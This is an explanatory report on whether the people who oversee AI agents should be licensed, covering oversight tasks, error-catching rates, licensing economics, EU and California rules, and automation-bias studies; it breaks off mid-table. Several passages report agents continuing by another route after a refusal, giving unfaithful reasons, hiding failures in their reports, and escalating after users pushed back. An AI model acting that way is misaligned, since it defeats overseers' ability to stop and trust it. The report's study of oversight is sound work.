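# Would licensing the human overseers of AI agents improve oversight?

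## What overseers of AI agents do and what a license would change

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The organization that uses an agent, its deployer, often assigns a person to oversee it. This overseer monitors the agent, approves or refuses its actions, and can stop it. Laws and company policies rely on overseers to catch agents' mistakes. Governments could require overseers to have a license, as they already do for physicians and lawyers, which would make it illegal to do the job without government permission. Whether this would lead overseers to catch more errors or would mainly limit who may hold the job depends first on what the job involves.

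### One shift, four tasks

An overseer on an evening shift at a wholesale company might handle requests from three agents in one queue. An accounts agent asks to pay $18,400 to a supplier whose bank details changed last week. A maintenance agent asks to delete 2,300 files it classed as duplicates. A coding agent asks to change the function that calculates sales tax. While more requests arrive, the overseer must approve each one, refuse it, or stop the agent.

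The visible part of an overseer's work is approving single actions, which depends heavily on what the screen shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that approval prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. Someone who approves the routine-looking "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever code that script contains. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Some platforms let the overseer do more than approve or reject an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who changes the details of an action or adds context before it runs.

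Monitoring a run means following an agent between its requests. The maintenance agent may have asked for nothing in half an hour while its log shows it opening payroll folders. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes such logs of plans, tool calls and reasoning as long, dense and produced faster than people can review them. Users nonetheless shift toward monitoring as they gain experience. The AI company Anthropic studied people using its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9% (The Greek Courier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). The experienced users also approved more actions automatically.

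When something looks wrong, the overseer has to intervene by correcting the action, halting the run or taking over the work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that overseers must both understand that action is needed and have the control to take it. Refusing a request does not always stop the agent. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, refused several requests and found that the agent continued by another route.

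Someone reviewing last month's payments can discover that the accounts agent misreads invoices in one currency, a pattern that nobody approving payments one by one would have noticed. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of review systemic oversight, which draws on data from days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesigning the system.

The wholesale company might want a bookkeeper for the payments, a programmer for the tax code and someone good with statistics for the monthly review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) divides overseers into subject experts, who can judge whether an output is right, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. A single license would have to favor one kind of knowledge or require both. It might also cover work that automated checks are taking over from people. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now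 the default in Claude Code* that an automated check would handle routine approvals by default on several of its plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Counting what an overseer catches

Two failings come up often in writing about this work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person approves many actions in a row.

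An approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people review an agent's actions. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. That may be so, but if 20 of every 1,000 proposed actions were wrong, a perfect overseer would still approve 98%.

Two rates are more informative. The hit rate is the share of an agent's errors that the overseer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct actions that the overseer stops. The table gives invented results for three overseers who each handle the same 1,000 actions, 20 of which are errors.

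| | Approves everything | Moderate | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 20 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Hit rate | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Correct actions stopped, of 980 | 0 | 49 | 196 |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Decisions that were right | 98% | 94.3% | 80% |

The overseer who approves everything is right most often but catches no errors. The suspicious overseer catches four more errors than the moderate one but wrongly stops 147 more actions, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 37 times as much harm as a false alarm. Deleting a customer database surely does that much harm, but misnaming a file does not.

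*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines the same tradeoff with AI models as the overseers. On 1,000 items, half of them flawed, giving the models a detailed record of how each item was produced cut the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. The detailed record was therefore worth using only if a miss was at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

A license could produce this kind of false improvement. If preparing for the exam only made people warier, their hit rate would rise but their judgment would be no better. Evidence of better oversight has to show either more errors caught at the same false alarm rate or fewer false alarms at the same hit rate. Anthropic found that 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands slipped into their sessions, but this result is incomplete because it doesn't show how often they would have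 stopped a safe command.

### What each credential forbids

People often use "license" to mean several different requirements. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman distinguished registration, certification and licensing by what each one prevents people from doing. Medicine has two more: board certification, a credential from a private specialty board, and recertification, the repeated testing or training required to keep a credential.

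| Requirement | What a person must do | What someone without it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Join an official list; there is no test | Work unlisted |
| Certification | Meet a standard | Use the title; the work stays legal |
| License | Satisfy a government authority | Do the work at all |
| Board certification | Satisfy a private board, in addition to holding a license | Claim the board's credential |
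| Recertification | Pass further tests or training at intervals | Keep the credential and whatever it permits |

Friedman used accountancy as his example of certification. In most American states at the time, anyone could practice as an accountant, but only people who had passed an exam could call themselves certified public accountants.

The difference between a voluntary certificate and a license is less clear in practice because employers can bar people who lack the certificate. *Does Licensing of Health Care Professionals Improve Health Care?* names board certification and hospital practicing privileges as private checks on quality that exist alongside the government's license. A hospital that lets only board-certified surgeons operate makes a voluntary credential compulsory for surgeons who work there, and large deployers could do the same with a certificate in oversight. A license goes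 further because it also binds the deployer. The wholesale company could no longer give the evening shift to a bookkeeper who knows every supplier but has not passed the exam.

### How a license could raise quality

The most obvious effect of a license is to screen out weak candidates. The benefit depends on whether exam scores predict performance on the job and on how many of the people who fail would otherwise have been hired. A license also makes people train, which helps overseers who do not know what a command will do but does little for those who know and have stopped reading after two hundred prompts.

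Employers can also use a license to confirm that someone they don't know has met a standard. A certificate serves the same purpose without barring people who lack one from doing the work.

Finally, an overseer who could lose a license for negligence has a reason to stay careful that a one-time certificate does not provide, as long as someone traces errors back to the overseer who missed them. The same threat also increases false alarms. An authority is unlikely to revoke a license because its holder stopped a harmless action, so the safest choice for the holder is to refuse anything doubtful.

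*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* cites four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Studying for a license adds knowledge, and the fear of losing their livelihood may keep overseers' intentions in line with the role. But a licensed overseer would still depend on the deployer for the authority to stop an agent, a readable log and enough time to read it.

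### Hidden quality and captured boards

The classic economic case for licensing starts with buyers who cannot tell good from bad. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates the problem with used cars. Suppose that quality varies evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is then worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them should be sold. But buyers cannot see quality. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell, so the cars on offer have an average quality of *p*/2 and are worth, on average, three quarters of *p* to a buyer. No buyer will pay *p* for such a car, so the market disappears.

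Something similar could happen in hiring. A deployer that cannot tell good overseers from bad ones offers an average wage, and the best candidates turn it down for better offers elsewhere. Akerlof extended the argument to employment, observing that a company cannot afford to use an untrained worker's talent until a credible institution has certified it. He listed licensing, guarantees and brand names among the institutions that counteract the problem, and warned that such institutions can concentrate power.

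Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) found that a minimum standard makes people better off in some markets. A summary by Healthcare Economist lists a low cost of providing quality as one condition that favors a standard. Leland also found that a minimum standard is generally not the best remedy, and that a profession left to set its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that hidden quality is a general problem but found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, and so concluded that hidden quality alone does not justify licensing.

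Friedman thought certification almost entirely answered the argument that people cannot recognize a good practitioner, because it gives them the information and lets them choose. His deeper objection to licensing was political. He argued that barbers care far more about the rules of barbering than their customers do, so barbers end up deciding who may become a barber. Stigler generalized the point in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that any occupation with enough political power will try to control entry, and that a license is an effective barrier because practicing without one is a crime. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler's article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

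To test his thesis, Stigler checked whether American states licensed an occupation earlier where its members were more numerous and more concentrated in cities, and he conceded that the results were "not robust." In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman later judged that capture theory seems to fit occupational licensing but does not easily explain the environmental and other "social" regulation that was spreading when Stigler wrote. A license for overseers would be an occupational license with a safety purpose, so Peltzman's judgment does not settle whether the theory would fit it.

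### When the customer is an employer

Nearly all of this theory is about clients such as patients and householders, who rarely hire a professional and cannot judge the result. Overseers mostly work for firms, which can watch them for months and test them by planting known mistakes (seeded errors) among their cases and counting how many they catch. The difficulty of judging quality is therefore a weaker argument for licensing here than in medicine. It still applies somewhat to firms that never run such tests, because real errors are rare and a poor overseer can look fine for a long time.

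Employers also influence whether an occupation becomes licensed. In Stigler's figures for 1960, about 40% of people in the fully licensed professions worked for an employer, compared with 89% in the unlicensed ones. He explained the difference by arguing that businesses have reason to oppose licensing the people they hire. If he was right, overseers would struggle to win a license by lobbying for it themselves. Others would have to push for it, perhaps legislators after an accident or companies that want to sell courses.

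A firm does not bear all the harm its AI agents can cause. If the accounts agent pays a fraudster, the wholesale company loses the money, but if an agent publishes customers' private data, the customers bear much of the harm. Friedman's own reasoning leaves room for a license in such cases, because he accepted harm to third parties, which he called "neighborhood effects," as the main argument that could justify one. His example was an incompetent physician who starts an epidemic. Third-party harm also weakens a more recent objection. The economist Jonathan Berk, interviewed by Stanford GSB (2018), argues that prices already fall to reflect the presence of charlatans, so standards mostly reduce competition. But a lower wage for a doubtful overseer compensates only the deployer, not the people whose data the agent exposed.

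So the case for licensing overseers rests mainly on harm to outsiders. But a firm that does not bear all the losses from errors has a motive to cut back on everything that prevents them, including staffing, time per request and the software that shows the overseer what an agent is doing. A license would set a minimum only for the overseer's qualifications, so the firm could comply by assigning one licensed overseer several hundred requests a shift.

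### Questions for judging a proposal

Anyone judging or designing a licensing requirement needs answers to the following questions, roughly in this order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. Which of the four tasks does the requirement cover, and what may a person without the credential no longer do?
2. Why do overseers miss errors at that task? If the cause is volume or a bad interface, can a better-qualified person overcome it?
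3. Where other occupations adopted the same kind of requirement, did the work improve, and what did it cost in lost entrants and higher prices?
4. Who would set the standard, and would they gain from setting it too high or too low?
5. How quickly would the knowledge behind the credential go out of date as agents change, and does recertification fix that?
6. Can an exam predict both the hit rate and the false alarm rate on the job?
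7. Could a duty on the deployer, regular testing with seeded errors or an automated check achieve as much without barring anyone from the work?
8. How large a gain would justify the cost, and what trial could detect it?

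## What current laws and proposals ask of overseers

No government appears to license the people who oversee AI agents, and as of early December 2026 no proposal specifically to license them seems to have official backing. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because it will require companies to assign some oversight work to competent people, though without making them pass an exam. California legislators have tried to require annual training for a smaller group but have not succeeded. The proposals that do involve a license would apply to everyone who uses a powerful AI system, or to the engineers who build one.

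### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the deployer and the provider, the organization that develops the AI system. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, read its output correctly, guard against automation bias, and reject a result or shut the system down. An inspector can check a stop button by pressing it, but it is much harder to check whether an overseer will still be alert to automation bias after three hours of correct outputs.

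Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. The next paragraph, as given in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves deployers free to organize their own resources for that oversight. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 26(2), as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

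The Act requires overseers to be competent, but Article 26(2) mentions no exam, license or outside body to assess them. On Friedman's scale, this falls short even of registration, because overseers do not have to put their names on a list. The duty falls on the company deploying the AI. An incompetent overseer breaks no rule in Article 26 by doing the job, but the company risks a fine for assigning them. AI Act Pilot, an unofficial compliance site, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

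Article 26 also applies only to high-risk systems. These are either safety-related parts of regulated products (Annex I) or systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit, education and the courts (Annex III). The wholesale company's three agents, which pay suppliers, delete files and edit tax code, probably fall outside both groups. If the company added an agent that ranked job applicants, the recruiter who reviewed its rankings would be an overseer under Article 26.

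Article 14 expects overseers to understand a system's limits, but that recruiter might lack information about them that training can't provide. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on how to apply the Act to hiring software built on another company's general-purpose model. They found that the firm building the hiring tool may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer, and that the deployer may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully.

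### When the duties apply

None of this binds deployers yet. The high-risk rules for the Annex III areas were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on July 27. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

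The delay came partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems. Further standards could make Article 14 more concrete, but they may do little to define what makes a deployer's employee competent, because conforming to them creates a presumption that a *system* complies with the Act.

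### The weaker duty on AI literacy

One duty about people's knowledge does apply now, and it covers all AI systems, including the wholesale company's. Article 4 concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The July amendments weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side:

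| | Original Article 4 | Article 4 since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must do | Take measures to ensure, as best they can, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among staff |
| Level that staff must reach | Sufficient for their role and context, but undefined | Companies need not guarantee "any specific level" for any individual |
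| Official help | None in the article | The Commission publishes practical examples, and a board of national representatives recommends common objectives |

The regulation's preamble attributes the change to reports from companies and other stakeholders that a strict duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and to data indicating that it burdened smaller firms in particular. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new duty as an obligation of means, which requires effort rather than a particular result. A license does require a result, because candidates must pass to be licensed.

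The change to Article 4 could also affect Article 26. VDE, a German engineering association, interprets the competence that Article 26(2) requires of overseers as competence "according to Art. 4". On that reading, the competence required of people who oversee high-risk systems depends on a duty that no longer sets any level. A stricter reading seems better, because Article 26(2) does not refer to Article 4, and calling some competence "necessary" implies a minimum that some people do not meet. But until a regulator or court decides, a deployer that wants to spend little on training can adopt the weaker reading.

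### California's attempts to require training

The earliest version of California's Senate Bill 833, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, declared an intent to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure, such as power and transport systems. The bill then became a much less drastic measure on human oversight, which the Senate passed 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025).

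The July 2025 text in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) covered state agencies that use AI to run or control access to critical infrastructure. Each agency would have had to designate at least one employee as "oversight personnel". A person would have monitored the system in real time and approved every plan or action before the system carried it out. If the oversight personnel decided that prior approval was too disruptive, the agency could have switched to periodic reviews of the system's actions. That exception might have become the usual practice at an agency whose systems make thousands of small decisions a day.

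Under the bill, the state's Department of Technology would have developed training in "AI safety protocols and risk management techniques", and oversight personnel would have had to complete it every year. The bill set no exam or passing score. It also did not distinguish between an employee who oversees AI at a dam and one who oversees it in a payment system, so the training would probably have produced experts in oversight who still depended on others for knowledge of dams or payments.

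Under the bill, those employees would also have evaluated each year whether their agency was complying and how well its AI systems were performing, and sent a summary to the Department of Technology. Overseers would therefore have helped report on their own oversight, even if they had missed errors all year.

SB 833 stalled in the Assembly in 2025. McNerney introduced a narrower bill the following February (DiFeliciantonio, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, 2026). That bill, SB 1011, covered electric and gas utilities. It would have required them to let "qualified utility personnel" override or modify the outcomes of automated systems (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, *SB 1011*, 2026). The Senate moved it to the inactive file on May 28 at McNerney's request (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026). SB 833 came up again in August 2026,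 and a committee held it back on August 13.

### A license for every user

A proposal for an "AI driver's licence" goes much further than the EU or California. It would make it illegal to use an advanced AI system without a license, and it suggests the EU's high-risk category as a way to decide which systems count. Everyone who uses such a system would need the license, including overseers and a great many people who aren't overseers.

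An international standards organization such as ISO would set the requirements. Independent organizations would teach the course and issue the license, and governments would inspect the issuers and the companies that deploy AI. Deployers would have to check that their users were licensed, and deployers and users alike would face penalties for breaking the rules. The course and exam would probably be online and take an estimated five to twelve hours in total. Under the proposal, a single license would cover every kind of system and would not normally expire, although fast-changing technology might justify a time limit.

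The proposal mainly aims to reduce deliberate misuse and careless practice in organizations, so its exam would test whether people know how to use AI safely and ethically, which is a different skill from catching an agent's errors. Five hours of online study might teach the recruiter what automation bias is, but it probably wouldn't show whether the recruiter could spot a badly ranked applicant.

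Letting independent organizations compete to issue the license would also give them a reason to make their exams easy, since candidates who need a license to keep their jobs have a strong incentive to choose the easiest one. According to the proposal, the cheapest and most convenient licenses would do best, which would encourage quick adoption. Government inspectors would have to stop issuers from competing on leniency, which would be difficult unless the inspectors had their own measure of what a good candidate can do.

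### A license for engineers

*AI's Hippocratic Oath*, a law review article by Sharma (2025), proposes licensing the engineers who build AI. It attributes the problem to engineers who do not know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. According to an article in Lawfare, the plan involves degrees from accredited universities, mandatory licenses, and independent organizations that write codes of conduct and technical guidelines. Engineers who broke the rules could be penalized or lose their licenses, and anyone without a license could not build commercial AI products.

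The plan would not license overseers, but part of its reasoning applies to them. A professional whose license depends on meeting a standard has grounds to refuse an employer's order that would violate it. A licensed overseer told to clear 400 requests in an hour could answer that doing so would put their license at risk, while an unlicensed one could cite only their own judgment. This would work only if the code of conduct limited how many requests an overseer may clear in an hour and the employer could not find another licensed overseer willing to exceed that limit.

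The proposal has attracted attention but not official support. According to Fordham, where Sharma teaches, a policy adviser mentioned it at a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, saw the appeal of the idea but doubted it was feasible. One reader, Petri Aukia, replied that licensing suits slow-moving fields with settled best practices, but would mean teaching and testing outdated skills in a fast-moving one. Sharma also treats professional protectionism, the danger Friedman and Stigler described, as a risk to counter.

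Another reader of Schneier's post, Adrian Gropper, came closer to proposing that overseers be licensed. Gropper pointed out that the Hippocratic oath was never meant for corporate employees, and proposed professional duties for engineers who *use* AI on behalf of clients, much as physicians need credentials to treat patients with drug companies' products. The comparison works best for an independent professional with clients, and an overseer employed by the company that runs the agent is in a weaker position.

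### Certificates without a license

The UK government has considered a credential for people who do related work, evaluating AI systems for the companies that build or use them. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, compared certifying these professionals with certifying their methods or accrediting their firms, and favored starting with the profession. The first steps were a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework that could later support a certification scheme. Uncertified people could still evaluate AI systems, and the plan does not cover employees who approve an agent's actions during a shift.

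Professional associations already offer voluntary certificates. The IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, offers one in AI auditing to people who already hold an audit credential. Both require an exam and continuing education. They cover subjects such as law, risk management and audit methods, which are useful for writing a company's oversight policy. Neither exam measures how many of an agent's errors a candidate catches or how many correct actions the candidate stops.

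The table compares these measures using the types of requirement described earlier.

| Measure and status | Type | Who it covers | Test, and who sets it | How often | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 4, in force | Duty on the company | Staff who work with any AI system | None; the company chooses its measures | Not specified | The person may still work |
| EU Article 26(2), from December 2027 | Duty on the company | Overseers of high-risk systems | None; the deployer judges competence | Not specified | The deployer may not assign the person |
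| California SB 833, stalled | Required training | Designated staff at state agencies | None; the state designs the training | Every year | The agency would break the law |
| AI driver's licence, proposal | License | Users of advanced AI systems | Short course and exam to an international standard | Once, perhaps with a time limit | Using the systems would be illegal |
| AI engineer license, proposal | License | Engineers who build commercial AI products | Accredited degree and license, under professional standards | Not settled, but revocable | Building the products would be illegal |
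| UK assurance roadmap, early stage | Possible certification | People who evaluate AI systems | Not settled | Not settled | The work stays legal |
| Governance and audit certificates, on sale | Certification | Anyone eligible who applies | Knowledge exam set by a private association | One exam, then continuing education | The work stays legal |

Article 26(2) and SB 833 are the two measures that address overseers directly, and neither includes a test. The two that involve a real license have no official backing and would not test oversight.

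### How attendance comes to count as competence

Suppose the wholesale company starts using the agent that ranks job applicants. It assigns a recruiter to review the rankings, has them watch a two-hour video and files the certificate. In 2028 an inspector asks how the company knows the recruiter has the necessary competence, and it produces the certificate. The inspector may suspect that the video taught very little, but the Act gives them no score or list of skills to judge the training against.

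Bauer explains why regulators are likely to end up checking paperwork instead of capability. Article 14 sets a standard of capability, but a regulator is no better placed than a customer to verify it. A regulator can see only that the company assigned someone and trained them, which is a poor proxy for capability even among highly qualified people. In a study that Bauer cites, 40 clinicians, who presumably had strong training records, diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

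Compliance advice already emphasizes training records. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act deployer complete operator guide*, written before the July amendments, notes that Article 4 prescribes no curriculum or exam. It recommends keeping an inventory of training and a record of who completed what and when, and suggests covering literacy and the competence of overseers in a single program. This is sensible advice for a company that expects an audit, but the company could follow all of it while the recruiter approves every ranking without reading it. Some companies have even less evidence of oversight; IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that when teams need to document competent oversight, they point to an organizational chart.

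It isn't certain that regulators will accept such evidence, since nobody has yet had to comply with Article 26. They may well be stricter about authority than about competence. Under draft European Commission guidelines that Bauer describes, adding a person does not remove a system from the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. An inspector can test this by asking the recruiter to reverse a ranking, but has no equally quick way to find out whether the recruiter would have noticed that the ranking was wrong.

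The vague wording is defensible. A recruiter and a bank's credit officer need different knowledge, and a detailed list written in 2024 would not have suited the agents of 2026. The word "necessary" lets the standard rise with the risk and change with the technology. But it also lets the deployer decide what is necessary, although applicants whom the agent wrongly rejects bear much of the harm when the deployer decides badly. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said exactly how companies should meet the requirement or how anyone will enforce it.

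Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, similarly argues that both the AI Act and the California proposal require someone to be present without ensuring that the person is able to oversee anything. Htin would rely on negligence law rather than licensing, with courts treating a deployer as negligent if it had not trained its overseers on simulated failures, such as a diagnostic system reporting a finding that does not exist. Htin also points to a limit on any standard of competence. If a hospital uses AI because it detects patterns in scans that people cannot see, a clinician cannot verify the result by looking at the scan, and no exam could certify the ability to do so.

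For tasks that people can do, a license would replace the deployer's opinion with a passing score, which an inspector could check in a minute. That would help only if the score reflected the ability to catch errors. An exam on the text of the AI Act would be as easy to inspect, but it would be little better than the video certificate as evidence of how the recruiter reviews a ranking. The company could offer better evidence without a license by giving the recruiter 200 past rankings, with errors planted in 20 of them. If the recruiter caught 14 of the errors and wrongly stopped 9 of the 180 sound rankings, the inspector could judge a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The Act does not require deployers to produce either number.

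## Why overseers miss errors and how much training helps

Suppose the overseer on the wholesale company's evening shift approves the $18,400 payment and the money goes to a fraudster. The overseer may not have known that a recent change of bank details is a common sign of fraud. The approval screen may have shown the amount and the supplier's name but not the change. Perhaps the screen did show the change, but the overseer looked at it for only two seconds because 40 more requests were waiting. Or perhaps the overseer was suspicious but had no power to hold a payment that the finance director wanted sent that night.

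These are failures of knowledge, information, attention and authority. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a paper on doctors' responsibility for AI, similarly says that a clinician cannot supervise a system without enough knowledge, authority, time, information or independence. A license directly addresses only knowledge, so its value depends on how many errors overseers miss because they know too little, and on whether training reduces that number.

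Nobody appears to have taken a single set of missed errors and worked out how many were due to each of the four causes. The evidence comes from separate studies, and the best experiments are in medicine, where researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong AI advice. Doctors in these experiments judge one recommendation at a time, so the results apply better to approving single requests than to monitoring an agent through a long run.

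### Attention and time

Anthropic's figures show that people approve nearly everything, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* partly explains why. The users who let their agents act without asking accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompts gave the user too little information to make an informed choice. The study concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything.

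A license could require holders to keep the prompts on, but they would then face the same hundreds of requests that made other users give up. The study collected only reports of damage, so it can't show how often a careful reviewer prevents damage.

Radiology provides more direct evidence that people with the right skills look less. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that tracked radiologists' gaze as they read mammograms with AI. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at those cases less often and for less time. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the drop, since these radiologists read mammograms for a living.

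Better AI can make overseers less attentive. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that as an AI system improves, its overseers have more reason to leave the work to it. Errors also become rarer. An overseer encounters an error every 50 actions on average if the agent makes 20 in 1,000, but only every 500 if it makes two. Dell'Acqua found that people and AI together may do best with a lower-quality AI, depending on the people's effort, learning and skills. Few deployers will buy a worse agent to keep their staff attentive, but the finding implies that an overseer who was attentive when they earned a license may be less so two years later simply because the agent has improved.

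Mitchell and colleagues explain the problem using a common distinction in psychology between quick, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Routine decisions encourage quick thinking, and people do not easily switch in the middle of a task. Early evidence suggests that people who work with coding agents mostly think quickly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching overseers to notice when their attention is flagging, which is probably the most a course can do about inattention. They do not estimate how many more errors overseers would catch as a result. An overseer who notices at request 200 that they have stopped reading also needs permission to take a break.

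### Information about what the agent did

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined how people use the logs of computer-use agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf. The researchers studied how 12 people verified an agent's work with existing tools, and then built a new interface. In a test with 12 participants, the new interface helped people find errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, without any change in their qualifications. Finding errors faster doesn't necessarily mean finding more of them, though it may well for an overseer who is short of time.

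Adding explanations to the AI's output is a less reliable remedy. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarizes an experiment with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Systematically biased AI models made their diagnoses less accurate, and explanations based on the patient's images did not offset the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check independently.

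An agent's own account of its work can also mislead overseers, so that even one who reasons well approves an error. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. In another study they cite, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

One trial suggests that information about an AI's accuracy can help even people who are already trained. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports on 72 physicians, all trained in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy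 on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a traffic-light color. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Both groups had training, so the cues must have provided something that the training had not. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be small. The case-by-case scores were averages from three other AI models, so the physicians did better partly because those models had already done some of the checking.

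Knowledge can sometimes make up for missing information. A programmer asked to approve "python3 setup.py" knows to open the script before deciding, while a bookkeeper may not realize there is a script to open. A course could teach overseers what to look for when a prompt contains too little information. The course would not help much if the system has no way to show the script, or if opening every script takes more time than overseers have in a shift.

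### Authority to stop the agent

Some overseers see the error and still can't prevent the harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures between people and AI agents in 695 cases. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect, for example because the agent never paused for approval. In 42 cases, someone recognized the problem and tried to stop the agent or hand the work to a person, but this did not restore control.

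In 25 of those 42 cases, the system continued or escalated after the user pushed back. Many of these cases involved systems with little autonomy. Users of the companion chatbot Replika, for example, reported that it kept making sexual advances after they had rejected them. A license would not have helped these users, who already knew what was wrong. The proportions may be quite different for agents in workplaces.

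An employer can also remove an overseer's authority without changing the software. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran on this kind of oversight for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

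Some participants decided alone. Others got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI. Those who decided alone favored women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women.

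These participants had been told about the AI's bias and were free to reject its advice, but the bias still affected their decisions. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The payments also complicate the result, because participants earned money according to how well their chosen applicants performed or how much they repaid, not for preventing discrimination, and most would have earned more by always following the AI.

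The follow-up interviews, with only 13 volunteers, are more informative about authority. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A recruiter could pass an exam on discrimination and still approve a biased ranking if their manager wants the vacancy filled quickly.

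### How far subject expertise protects people

Experience in a subject only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

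| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
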